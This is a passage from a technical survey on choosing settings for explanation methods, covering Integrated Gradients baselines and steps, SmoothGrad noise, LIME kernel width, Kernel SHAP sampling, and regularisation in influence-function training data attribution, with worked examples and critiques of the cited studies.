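or 4.4 with 10 steps, 4.08 with 50 and 4.02 with 200. Someone who accepts an error of 2 per cent can stop at 50. If the right number isn't known in advance, doubling $m$ until the gap is small enough costs less than twice as much as the final run alone.

The position of the points matters too. With the gradient taken at the middle of each step, the sum is exactly 4 for any $m$, because the gradient of $x^2$ is a straight line. The gradients of networks are less regular, but better-placed points can still save computation. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) used 64 midpoint steps for tabular data and 50 Gauss-Legendre steps, which are unevenly spaced and weighted, for images.

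Evenly spaced steps are often wasteful because the output changes mostly near the baseline. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) plotted an image classifier's output at 500 points along the path from a baseline to a photograph. The output rose quickly and then stayed almost flat, so most of the points added very little.

They suggest judging the gap against the size of the output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, divides the gap by the change in the prediction between baseline and input and reports a percentage. That percentage is useless when the two outputs are nearly equal, because the divisor is then close to zero.

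The gap can also be small because large errors cancel. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at the input (2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the exact attributions are 4 and −4. A single step gives 8 and −8, which add up to the correct total of zero. It therefore helps to compare the maps from $m$ and $2m$ steps as well.

*GNN-VIEW* makes this comparison with a correlation, which would also miss the error here because the two-step values, 6 and −6, correlate perfectly with 8 and −8. The mean absolute difference between the two maps is 2, which does reveal the error. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used this measure on AlexNet to compare maps from 1 to 256 steps with a 300-step reference, and chose 128 steps.

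### Choosing a baseline

Since every baseline passes the completeness check, choosing one requires other criteria. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions explain the whole score, but they point out that this isn't sufficient. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope could have an "elephant" score of zero and still show a microscope, so the baseline should also contain no signal.

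"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies the zero vector as a baseline for text by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Its baseline for the translation model keeps the start and end markers and sets only the other tokens to zero.

A baseline of zero isn't always neutral. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline are both zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the reading no importance, although it would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline gives black pixels no importance, even when they make up the object, as on a killer whale.

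Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives for images.

| Baseline | How it represents missing information | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | every pixel has that colour | ignores pixels of that colour |
| Maximum distance | each pixel takes the allowed value farthest from its own | still contains much of the original image |
| Blurred image | fine detail disappears | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
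| Uniform noise | any allowed value is equally likely | may match some pixels by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the image | values near the original are more likely | may match some pixels, and needs a noise level |
| Training images | values come from real examples | needs many samples |

Averaging over many baselines reduces the chance matches. This is the idea behind expected gradients, which draws a baseline $x'$ from a distribution $D$ and a random point on the path for each sample:

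$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Suppose a network's output is $1 - x$ for a pixel that ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so darker pixels score higher. A black pixel gets an attribution of 0 with a black baseline, 1 with a white baseline and 0.5 on average with uniform noise. Averaging over noise baselines therefore gives black pixels a nonzero attribution, but the user has to choose the noise distribution. It also takes more samples to satisfy completeness, because the estimate averages over baselines as well as along the path.

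Sturmfels and colleagues tested these baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Uniform noise and training images did better than most. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when they removed pixels by blurring them, which is the fill-baseline matching problem described earlier. When they removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. They did not conclude which baseline is best.

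They also show why looking at the maps is a poor way to decide. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label, and the network learned to rely on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while an edge detector drew neat outlines of the digits. Someone choosing by eye would probably prefer the edge detector, even though its output doesn't depend on the network.

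Murphy and Shrestha's later results don't show a clear advantage for training images as baselines either. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, expected gradients scored below Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline on all four of their measures. On a ResNet-50, each method was ahead on two. This is a weak test of averaging, since expected gradients used only 50 samples, compared with 500 in Sturmfels and colleagues' work. The zero baseline was also probably the dataset's average colour rather than black, because Murphy and Shrestha normalised the images first. Anyone who reports a "zero baseline" should say whether it is zero before or after normalisation.

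For scientific data, domain knowledge may suggest a baseline. *GNN-VIEW* uses the climatological mean of each field, so its attributions explain why a forecast differs from the one for average conditions. This comparison is clearer than one with a zero baseline, which would represent a planet with zero temperature and pressure.

### Replacing the baseline with a range of inputs

The baseline also determines which inputs lie on the path, and these can affect the attributions even if they are far from the input being explained. Murphy and Shrestha showed this with a function of two variables that had a single bump. They moved the bump in a circle around the baseline while explaining the same point, far outside the circle. The Integrated Gradients attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the point.

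Their alternative, Reveal-IG, follows a path through probability distributions. For images, it starts with noise that has the same average and spread as the data, then gradually moves the noise's average to the photograph and reduces its spread. At each stage, it averages the network's output over noisy images and attributes the changes in that average to the pixels. The bump affected Reveal-IG too, but less.

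With pixels ranked by positive evidence, Reveal-IG had the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores on the ResNet-50, at 0.234 against 0.104 for the next best method. It also had the highest correlation between predicted and observed changes, 0.080 against 0.036, though both values are low. A Reveal-IG explanation took about 1.1 seconds, seven times as long as Integrated Gradients.

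With Reveal-IG, the user still has to choose the type of noise and how much of it remains at the end of the path. If some noise remains, the attributions add up to a change in the network's average output over noisy copies of the photograph, not the change in its output for the photograph itself.

Murphy and Shrestha tried setting the final noise separately for each image, using a binary search to find the largest noise level at which the average class score was at least 95 per cent of its original value. This rule avoids noise that makes the object unrecognisable to the network, but a fixed level of 0.25 beat it on three of four measures.

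| Final noise | Insertion minus deletion, by size | Insertion minus deletion, positive evidence | Relevance mass | Correlation with output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.537 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.177 | 0.597 | 0.054 |
| Chosen for each image | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.609 | 0.067 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the fixed level, because Murphy and Shrestha appear to have compared noise levels on the same images they used for the main results. The per-image rule also estimated the average score from only ten noisy copies. Still, the result suggests that adapting the setting to each image isn't necessarily better than using a good fixed one.

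### The noise level for SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues noted that the ideal noise level depends on the image, so their range of 10 to 20 per cent is only a starting point. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice as a trade-off between locality and stability.

The order of the calculation matters when gradients are averaged over noisy samples. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of a smoothed network. For example, if the gradient is 1 in half of the samples and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 1. A noise level tuned for one version shouldn't be copied to the other.

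A fixed noise level also pushes some pixel values outside their possible range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured this on 1,000 ImageNet images with noise at 20 per cent of the range. On average, 12.62 per cent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range.

Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, based on its distance from the nearer end of the range:

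$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\ x_{\max} - x_i)}{z_c}.$$

The constant $z_c$ depends on a confidence level $c$. Zhou and colleagues recommend $c = 0.95$, for which their formula gives $z_c = 2.24$. They meant to allow at most 5 per cent of a pixel's values outside the range, but the formula allows at most 2.5 per cent. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula works out as follows.

| Pixel value | SmoothGrad noise | SmoothGrad values out of range | AdaptGrad noise | AdaptGrad values out of range |
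|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.20 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.20 | 1.2% | 0.22 | 2.5% |

AdaptGrad adds slightly more noise than SmoothGrad to mid-grey pixels and none to black or white ones, so the neighbourhood it averages over depends on the brightness of the image. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that basing the noise level on only the nearer end of the pixel range may leave more of the original gradient noise in the map.

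On a ResNet-50, the sparseness score was 0.554 for SmoothGrad, 0.563 for the plain gradient and 0.566 for AdaptGrad, and the order was the same on the other two networks. These differences are small, and a sparser map isn't necessarily more faithful. The AdaptGrad paper used four measures, which didn't include deletion or insertion. It also describes $c$ as an empirical choice, so AdaptGrad replaces one unexplained number with another, though the new one has a clearer meaning.

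Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, offer an explanation of why different noise levels can give conflicting maps. They split the network's response into slow and fast variations. A fast variation is one where the output rises and falls many times as a pixel's value changes. (This isn't the same thing as fine detail in the picture, though they found that networks are more likely to respond to fine detail in this way.) Taking the gradient amplifies fast variations, and averaging over noise suppresses them. For ordinary SmoothGrad with one input, a variation with frequency $\omega$ gets a weight proportional to

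$$\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2},$$

which is largest at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$. Doubling the noise halves that frequency, so the two maps emphasise different parts of the network's response. One pixel can rank above another at low noise and below it at high noise without any sampling error.

One rule for choosing the noise level uses a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. It calculates the average at several noise levels $\sigma$, multiplies each average by $\sigma^{5/2}$, which is meant to correct for the way noise weakens the signal, and picks the level with the largest result. The rule reportedly adapted to a second dataset, of food photographs, and could improve scores there.

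However, the theory behind the rule doesn't hold in general. For $f(x) = \sin(kx)$, their formula predicts that the average squared gradient falls towards zero as noise increases, but it settles at $k^2/2$, half its maximum. Multiplied by $\sigma^{5/2}$, it would keep growing, so the rule would always choose the highest noise level available. On real photographs they did find a best level, so the rule may still be useful, but it needs the same testing as any other objective. Squaring the gradient also removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class.

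### The kernel width for LIME

*BayLIME* (2020) notes that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings for LIME, and that the usual approach is to try several and see whether the explanations make sense. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as still under discussion. It adds that the kernel width should be small where the model is highly nonlinear, but that users often don't know how the model behaves around their input.

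*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) turns the choice of kernel width into a search with a single target. It starts from a trade-off between fit and stability. A narrow kernel covers a small region, where a straight line usually fits a smooth model well. But the samples in that region lie close together, so small differences between them can change the slope considerably from run to run. A wide kernel gives steadier slopes but a poorer fit.

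The user picks a target for the fit, measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the linear explanation captures. OptiLIME then looks for the largest width that meets the target $\tilde R^2$, since that should give the steadiest explanation. The search maximises

$$\ell(w) = \begin{cases} R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) \le \tilde R^2,\\ 2\tilde R^2 - R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) > \tilde R^2.\end{cases}$$

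With a target $R^2$ of 0.9, a kernel width with an $R^2$ of 0.8 scores 0.8, one with 0.9 scores 0.9, and one with 0.95 scores 0.85. The formula penalises fits above the target because a wider kernel could have met it with more stability.

Visani and colleagues tested OptiLIME on a function with one input. As the kernel widened, $R^2$ fell and stability rose, apart from random noise. With a target $R^2$ of 0.9, a Bayesian search of 20 random trials and 40 further ones found a width near 0.3. This value can't be used directly in software that follows the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues, because that formula divides the squared distance by the width squared, while OptiLIME divides it by the width. A width of 0.3 in OptiLIME corresponds to about 0.55 in the Ribeiro formula.

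The search could also use much less compute. The kernel width changes only the weights of the samples, so the same samples can be reused for every width. With 5,000 samples per explanation, 60 separate LIME runs need 300,000 model evaluations, while reweighting one set of samples needs only 5,000. The user can then repeat the chosen width with a few new sets of samples to check its stability.

### What goes wrong at small widths

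LIME's regression normally includes a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues argue that the penalty does harm here. It helps with noisy data, but LIME's data come straight from the model and contain no noise.

The damage is worst with a narrow kernel. For one feature, measured from the input being explained, and a model that is a straight line through that point with slope $b$, the estimated slope is

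$$\hat b = b\,\frac{S}{S + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty and $S$ adds up the squared distances of the samples, each multiplied by its kernel weight. Suppose the true slope is 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, LIME's default according to Visani and colleagues. If $S$ is 99, the estimate is 2.97. A narrower kernel that reduces $S$ to 1 gives 1.5, and one that reduces it to 0.1 gives 0.27. The feature seems to lose its importance, although the model hasn't changed.

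The user should therefore set the penalty to zero before tuning the width. Without a penalty, however, a very narrow kernel may leave fewer influential samples than coefficients, so the regression can fit those samples perfectly and reach an $R^2$ near 1 without describing the model. To avoid this, the effective number of samples, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$, should be well above the number of features.

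The argument for a good fit at small widths also assumes a smooth model. Visani and colleagues' medical example used gradient boosting to predict the risk of death from 79 features. Gradient boosting usually combines decision trees, whose output changes in steps. Very close to an input, the output is usually flat, so every slope is zero. A slightly wider kernel may include a sudden jump. $R^2$ therefore need not fall steadily as the kernel widens, and the user should plot it against kernel width before relying on the search.

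In that example, OptiLIME chose a somewhat larger width for a patient aged 65 than for one aged 49. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the older patient and by 0.79 for the younger. The model may well treat age differently at 65, but part of the gap could come from the different widths. Repeating both explanations at the same width would help to separate the two effects. The target of 0.9 is also a judgement, which Visani and colleagues call reasonable but do not derive.

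### Samples and background data for Kernel SHAP

For Kernel SHAP, *Improving KernelSHAP* recommends sampling feature subsets until the largest standard deviation among the Shapley estimates falls below a small fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. The software can measure the standard deviation by comparing independent estimates from smaller batches of the same samples.

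The rule can also forecast the cost. The variance of the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP falls in proportion to $1/n$, so if the largest standard deviation is $s$ after $n$ samples, the total needed is about

$$n\left(\frac{s}{t\,(\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min})}\right)^2,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ and $\phi_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest estimates. If these are 2.0 and −0.5, the standard deviation has to fall below 0.025. A value of 0.1 after 1,000 samples means that the user needs about 16,000.

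The rule has two weaknesses. When all the features have nearly equal Shapley values, the gap is close to zero and the software may never stop, so it also needs a maximum number of samples. The ranking can also remain uncertain even when the estimates are precise. If two features differ by 0.01 and each has a standard deviation of 0.025, another run could easily reverse their order. Anyone reporting only the top few features should check the gap between the last one included and the first one left out.

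*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, applies a similar rule to many inputs at once. It estimates the standard deviations by resampling the subsets already evaluated, and adds more subsets until the median across the inputs falls below the threshold. The median suits a summary of a dataset, but almost half of the individual explanations could still be above the threshold. Every input should meet the threshold if each person will receive their own explanation.

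None of these checks covers the error from a small background set. For the model $f(x) = 3x$, the Shapley value at $x = 2$ is 6 minus three times the background average. If $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 in the population, a random background of 50 examples gives the Shapley value a standard error of 0.42. Evaluating more subsets doesn't reduce this error. A background of 5,000 would reduce it to 0.04, but each subset would need 100 times as many model runs.

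The simplest check is to draw a second background set of the same size and repeat the explanation. If the important attributions change, the set is too small. This check helps in choosing the set's size, but not who should be in it. A loan applicant's attributions have a different meaning when the background set is all applicants than when it is only approved applicants, and both sets can give stable results.

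### Rules and remaining choices

| Setting | Rule | What the user still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients: steps | double them until the completeness gap and the change in the map are both small | how much error is acceptable |
| Integrated Gradients: baseline | reject baselines that contain signal or have an output far from neutral | what the input should be compared with |
| Expected gradients: samples | add more until completeness holds and repeated maps agree | which distribution to draw from |
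| Reveal-IG: final noise | start from 0.25 in normalised units | whether noisy copies are a fair stand-in for the input |
| SmoothGrad: noise | 10–20% of the input range, or AdaptGrad with $c = 0.95$ | how large a neighbourhood to describe |
| LIME: kernel width | the largest width that meets a target $R^2$ | the target, and whether all inputs should share a width |
| LIME: ridge penalty | zero, if enough samples lie nearby | how many samples are enough |
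| Kernel SHAP: subsets | stop when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the range of estimates | whether every input must pass |
| Kernel SHAP: background size | redraw the set and compare the explanations | how much change is acceptable |
| Kernel SHAP: background population | no numerical rule | whom or what to compare the input with |

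## Tuning attribution to training examples

Training data attribution scores training examples, such as photographs or documents, instead of input features. Each score estimates how much an example contributed to an output. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled examples and to select training data. Testing the scores directly requires training new networks, while the checks in the previous section only require extra runs of a finished network, so tuning takes far more computation.

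### Influence functions

One way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the network and see how the output changes. An influence function estimates that change without retraining. For a test example $z'$ and a training example $z_i$, the score is

$$\tau(z', z_i) = -\nabla f(z')^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i),$$

where $f$ is the output being explained and $L$ is the training loss. Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights, not the pixels. $H$ is the curvature matrix (the second derivatives of the training loss), $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. A training example can move the weights a long way in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, so the inverse of $H$ gives flat directions a lot of weight.

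When $H$ is nearly singular, the curvature in some directions is almost zero, and dividing by it gives very large numbers. With regularisation, the formula divides by $\mu + \lambda$ in a direction with curvature $\mu$, which limits the effect of the flattest directions.

Many methods replace $H$ with the empirical Fisher matrix $F$, the average of $\nabla L(z_i)\nabla L(z_i)^\top$ over the training set. Computing $F$ requires only first derivatives. With 5,000 training examples, $F$ has rank at most 5,000, so for a network with a million weights it can't be inverted unless a positive $\lambda$ is added to its diagonal.

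Suppose a network has two weights, with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, and the output's gradient is (1, 0.01). Training example A has a negative loss gradient of (1, 0), and example B has one of (0, 0.04). With a regularisation strength of $\lambda = 0$, A scores 1 and B scores 4. With $\lambda = 0.01$, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.04, so the choice of $\lambda$ determines which example looks more important.

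TracIn, TRAK and LoGra also compare training and test gradients. TracIn leaves out the curvature matrix and sums the products of these gradients over checkpoints saved during training. TRAK uses a curvature matrix but first compresses the gradients with a random projection. LoGra compresses each layer's gradient with two small projections, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs.

### The linear datamodeling score

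The usual test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the attributions predict the results of retraining:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all the same size (half the examples, for instance).
2. Train a new network on each subset and record its output for the test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attributions of the examples in the subset.
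4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other test examples and average the results.

For example, suppose the attributions predict 5, 2, 1 and −2 for four subsets, and the retrained networks give 2.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.2. The attributions put the two middle subsets in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up attributions ignores joint effects. If two training photographs are near-duplicates, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes the output. No pair of individual scores can represent this, just as no single score could for the interchangeable features $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the three-feature model.

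### Why LDS makes tuning expensive

The retrained outputs don't depend on the attribution method's settings, so the same bank of retrained networks can score every candidate setting. But the user has to build the bank before scoring any of them. If one training run takes ten hours, 50 runs take 500 hours, and a new dataset or architecture needs a new bank. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, puts the usual number of retraining runs in the hundreds.

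Random variation in training adds to the cost, because retraining on the same subset with another seed gives a different output. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how this lowers the measured correlation. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \kappa/R}},$$

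where $R$ is the number of runs per subset and $\kappa$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to subsets. For a ResNet-9 (a small convolutional classifier) on the CIFAR-10 images, the median $\kappa$ was 3.43. At that value, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.24 with one run per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with twenty.

For any one test example, this factor is the same for every candidate setting. The noise therefore doesn't bias the choice towards a particular $\lambda$, but it makes the gaps between candidates smaller and harder to detect.

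Vary and colleagues estimate the seed variance from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. On one image task and two text tasks, they reproduced the standard five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. With a separate correction for having few subsets, 32 subsets matched the accuracy of 96. Even with these savings, a user still needs dozens of trained networks.

### How much the settings matter

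Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* as the first large-scale study of these settings. They tested TracIn, TRAK, LoGra and three versions of influence functions that differ in how they handle the inverse curvature matrix. They used a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 (a two-class image dataset), and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Each experiment was a grid search over one or two settings, with the others at their defaults. They computed LDS from 50 retrained models.

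Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. In one case, lowering the regularisation strength from its default of 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the LDS of an influence function to a third. This result doesn't show how much tuning could improve on the default.

The best values didn't transfer between tasks. Wang and colleagues also varied the training checkpoint used to compute the gradients. The checkpoint after five epochs was best for the MNIST network but did poorly for the ResNet-9. They could not explain why later checkpoints sometimes gave a lower LDS. Unlike the other settings, the choice of checkpoint changes which network is being explained, so a user who wants to explain the final network should be wary of tuning the checkpoint.

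The settings also interact. TRAK's developers had found that larger projections could lower its LDS, which was puzzling because a larger projection keeps more information. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK with 8,192 dimensions did badly when regularisation was low, but beat smaller projections once they tuned $\lambda$. TRAK uses no regularisation by default, so someone who tuned only the projection size would probably choose one that was too small.

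### Choosing the regularisation strength without retraining

Wang and colleagues then derived a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining networks. LDS is hard to analyse because a rank correlation has no useful derivative and depends on which subsets the user draws. They replaced it with the Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size, which they could differentiate with respect to $\lambda$. In their experiments, LDS usually rose to a peak and then fell as $\lambda$ increased, so the best value should be where the derivative reaches zero.

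That derivative still contains the outputs of retrained networks. Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they separated those outputs from the rest and showed that the correlation is still rising whenever

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{o\,t_1}} > \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}} = \xi(\lambda), \qquad t_k = \nabla f(z')^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F\,\nabla f(z').$$

On the left, $r$ is proportional to the covariance between the predicted and retrained outputs, and $o$ depends on how much including each training example changes the output. Computing $r$ and $o$ requires retraining, while the right-hand side, $\xi$, requires only the finished network. Wang and colleagues call $\xi$ the surrogate indicator. Both sides lie between 0 and 1 if $r$ is positive.

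To apply the rule, the user computes $\xi$ for each candidate $\lambda$, averages it over some test examples, and picks the candidate with the average closest to 0.5. For the two-weight network, the values are:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Indicator ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.0014 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.995 |

The rule selects $\lambda = 0.0014$. The indicator approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature, because the formula then treats all directions nearly alike, whatever their curvature. An indicator value of 0.5 is a compromise between ignoring the curvature and letting the flattest directions dominate.

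The indicator also has a practical advantage over a fixed default, because the rule adjusts $\lambda$ to the scale of each network's curvature. If all the curvatures were ten times larger, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.01 would regularise much less, whereas multiplying both the curvatures and $\lambda$ by ten leaves $\xi$ unchanged.

### What the derivation assumes

The theory supports only part of this rule. Wang and colleagues prove that the correlation rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero, provided that several assumptions hold:

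- The test example's gradient has about the same relative size in each direction as the training gradients.
- The link between training gradients and retrained outputs is weak enough in flat directions.
- The effects of including each training example are a linear combination of the columns of the training-gradient matrix.
- The smallest nonzero curvature is small enough.
- The attributions have a positive covariance with the retrained outputs when $\lambda$ is close to zero.

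They prove the last of these only for test examples that are also in the training set, and they acknowledge that the assumptions don't always strictly hold. The derivation also assumes the network has fully minimised its training loss, which real training often doesn't achieve.

Experiments, not a theorem, support the claim that LDS has a single peak. The threshold of 0.5 also comes from the experiments. The inequality compares $\xi$ with a quantity that varies by task, which Wang and colleagues replaced with a constant because it worked. The inequality is also only a sufficient condition, so the correlation may keep rising after the inequality fails.

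### How close the rule comes

They tested the rule on TRAK and on influence functions that use the Fisher matrix, in six set-ups: logistic regression on MNIST with and without projection, a small network on MNIST with two projection sizes, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and a Music Transformer trained on piano performances. The selected $\lambda$ gave a much higher LDS than no regularisation, and in many cases the LDS was close to the best value on the curve. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate the gaps from the best value, so an average gap is not available.

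As an alternative, they tried setting $\lambda$ to the curvature at a fixed percentile, such as the 10th or the 50th, but no percentile worked well in all cases. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well as 0.5, because the indicator changes quickly in that range, so all three give similar values of $\lambda$. Changing the subset size from half the training data to a quarter or three quarters changed the shape of the LDS curves little.

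The threshold appears to have come from the same six set-ups used to test it, so none of them is an independent check. The test also left out LoGra and GPT-2, although GPT-2 was in the sensitivity study. The rule selects only $\lambda$, so the projection size and the checkpoint have to be chosen some other way.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, explain why regularisation and projection size interact. Without regularisation, a projection preserves the influence scores exactly only if it has at least as many dimensions as $F$ has nonzero curvatures. With regularisation, the size needed for a given error depends on the effective dimension,

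$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda},$$

where $\mu_j$ are the curvatures. Suppose 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and another 4,900 have 0.0001. The effective dimension is about 2,550 at $\lambda = 0.0001$ but only 148 at $\lambda = 0.01$, so the stronger regularisation permits a much smaller projection.

Results conflict on how much the number of projection dimensions matters. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) tested TRAK and a variant on image generators and found that regularisation was critical, while going from 4,096 to 32,768 dimensions made little difference. In *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), using 16 times as many dimensions raised LoGra's LDS on the smallest GPT-2 model from 0.137 to 0.312 and storage from 36 to 575 GiB. The image experiments may already have had more dimensions than they needed, which could explain the difference.

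Hu and colleagues also show that the error introduced by projection can be a poor substitute for LDS when choosing $\lambda$. Minimising this error requires no retraining, but it would select too much regularisation, because the error tends to shrink as $\lambda$ grows while LDS usually peaks at an intermediate value. The error shrinks because strong regularisation makes the curvature matter less.

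Their own procedure first selects $\lambda$ by its score on the final task, using a small validation set and a large projection. It then increases the projection size to between 10 and 100 times $d_\lambda$. If the score is LDS, the first step still requires retrained networks. The procedure doesn't use the surrogate indicator, although three of the four authors also worked on the 2025 study.

### Checking a cheap score against an expensive one

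For very large models, even one retraining run may take too much compute. Li and colleagues instead use a tail-patch score. They train the model for one more step on the examples with the highest attributions and measure how much the probability of the target output rises. They compared this score with LDS on the small GPT-2 model, where they could compute both. For models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, they used the tail-patch score and had a language model rate how relevant the top retrieved example was to each query. They could not check either measure against LDS at that size.

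*Bergson* provides another proxy, which tests whether attribution can retrieve training examples that logically entail a given fact. This test may suit some users better than LDS. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that agreement with noisy retraining results doesn't guarantee better retrieval.

Feature attribution has the same problem in a milder form. A deletion score needs no retraining, but a search may still rely on a cheaper substitute, such as a coarser curve or a few random samples. Before relying on a substitute, the user can run both scores on a few dozen inputs and a handful of settings, then calculate

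$$J(h_{\text{best}}) - J(h_{\text{cheap}}),$$

where $J$ is the expensive score, $h_{\text{best}}$ the setting it ranks highest and $h_{\text{cheap}}$ the setting that the cheap score selects. This difference shows how much the shortcut costs.

LDS at least compares attributions with the observed outputs of retrained networks. When a low-compute feature-attribution score is checked against sampled Shapley values, however, the result depends on the baseline and feature grouping used to compute those values.

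## Averaging or learning explanations instead of picking one setting

A search over settings can only choose among the maps the attribution method can produce. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why, if a score defines a good explanation, we shouldn't look directly for the explanation with the best score.

### Solving for the best score

Their target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every number of removed words. This equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, so it depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words. A 19-word sentence, the average length in their data, has about $10^{17}$ possible orders. Beam search finds a good one without trying them all:

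1. Try each word in first place and calculate what that step adds to the score.
2. Keep the $B$ best partial orders.
3. Extend each of them with every remaining word, add the new step's contribution, and again keep the best $B$.
4. Repeat until every word has a place.

This works because the score is a sum with one term per step, and each term depends only on which words have been placed so far. In the three-feature model $f = 5\max(x_1, x_2) + 3x_3$, each step adds the output with only the placed features present, minus the output with those features removed. Putting $x_1$ first adds 5 − 8 = −3, and putting $x_3$ first adds 3 − 5 = −2, so a search with $B=1$ starts with $x_3$. It ends with the order $x_3, x_1, x_2$, which had the best insertion minus deletion in the earlier table. A wider beam also keeps orders that score worse at first but may have a better total.

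Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 4.75 s |
| Beam search, $B=1$ | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 | 0.38 s |
| Beam search, $B=100$ | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 4.37 s |

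On short sentences, solving for the score is no slower than running LIME, but the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. With $B=1$, the search needs about 380 runs for 19 words, 2,450 for an image divided into 49 segments, and 2.5 billion for the individual pixels of a 224×224 image.

Beam search is useful even to someone who plans to keep using LIME, because it shows how much tuning could improve the score. No LIME setting can beat the best possible order, so if a tuned LIME reached 0.71 on these reviews, there would probably be little room left to improve the score.

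Infidelity, the squared error in predicting output changes, doesn't even need a search. Yeh and colleagues derive a formula for the attributions that minimise it, which is equivalent to

$$a^* = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(s(x) - s(x - I))\bigr].$$

This is ordinary least squares, with each random perturbation $I$ as a data point and the change in output as the value to predict. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations that remove random squares, the solution had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for Kernel SHAP, the best existing method.

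Solving the formula for a score still leaves a setting to choose, the perturbation $I$, and that choice determines the attribution method. If $I$ is a tiny change to one pixel, the solution is the plain gradient. If $I$ removes one whole pixel, the solution multiplied by the input is occlusion. If $I$ removes subsets of pixels, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, the same product gives the Shapley values.

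As with influence functions, the matrix can't always be inverted. Yeh and colleagues suggest adding a small number to its diagonal, but the size of that number is another setting to choose.

### What a solved explanation can lose

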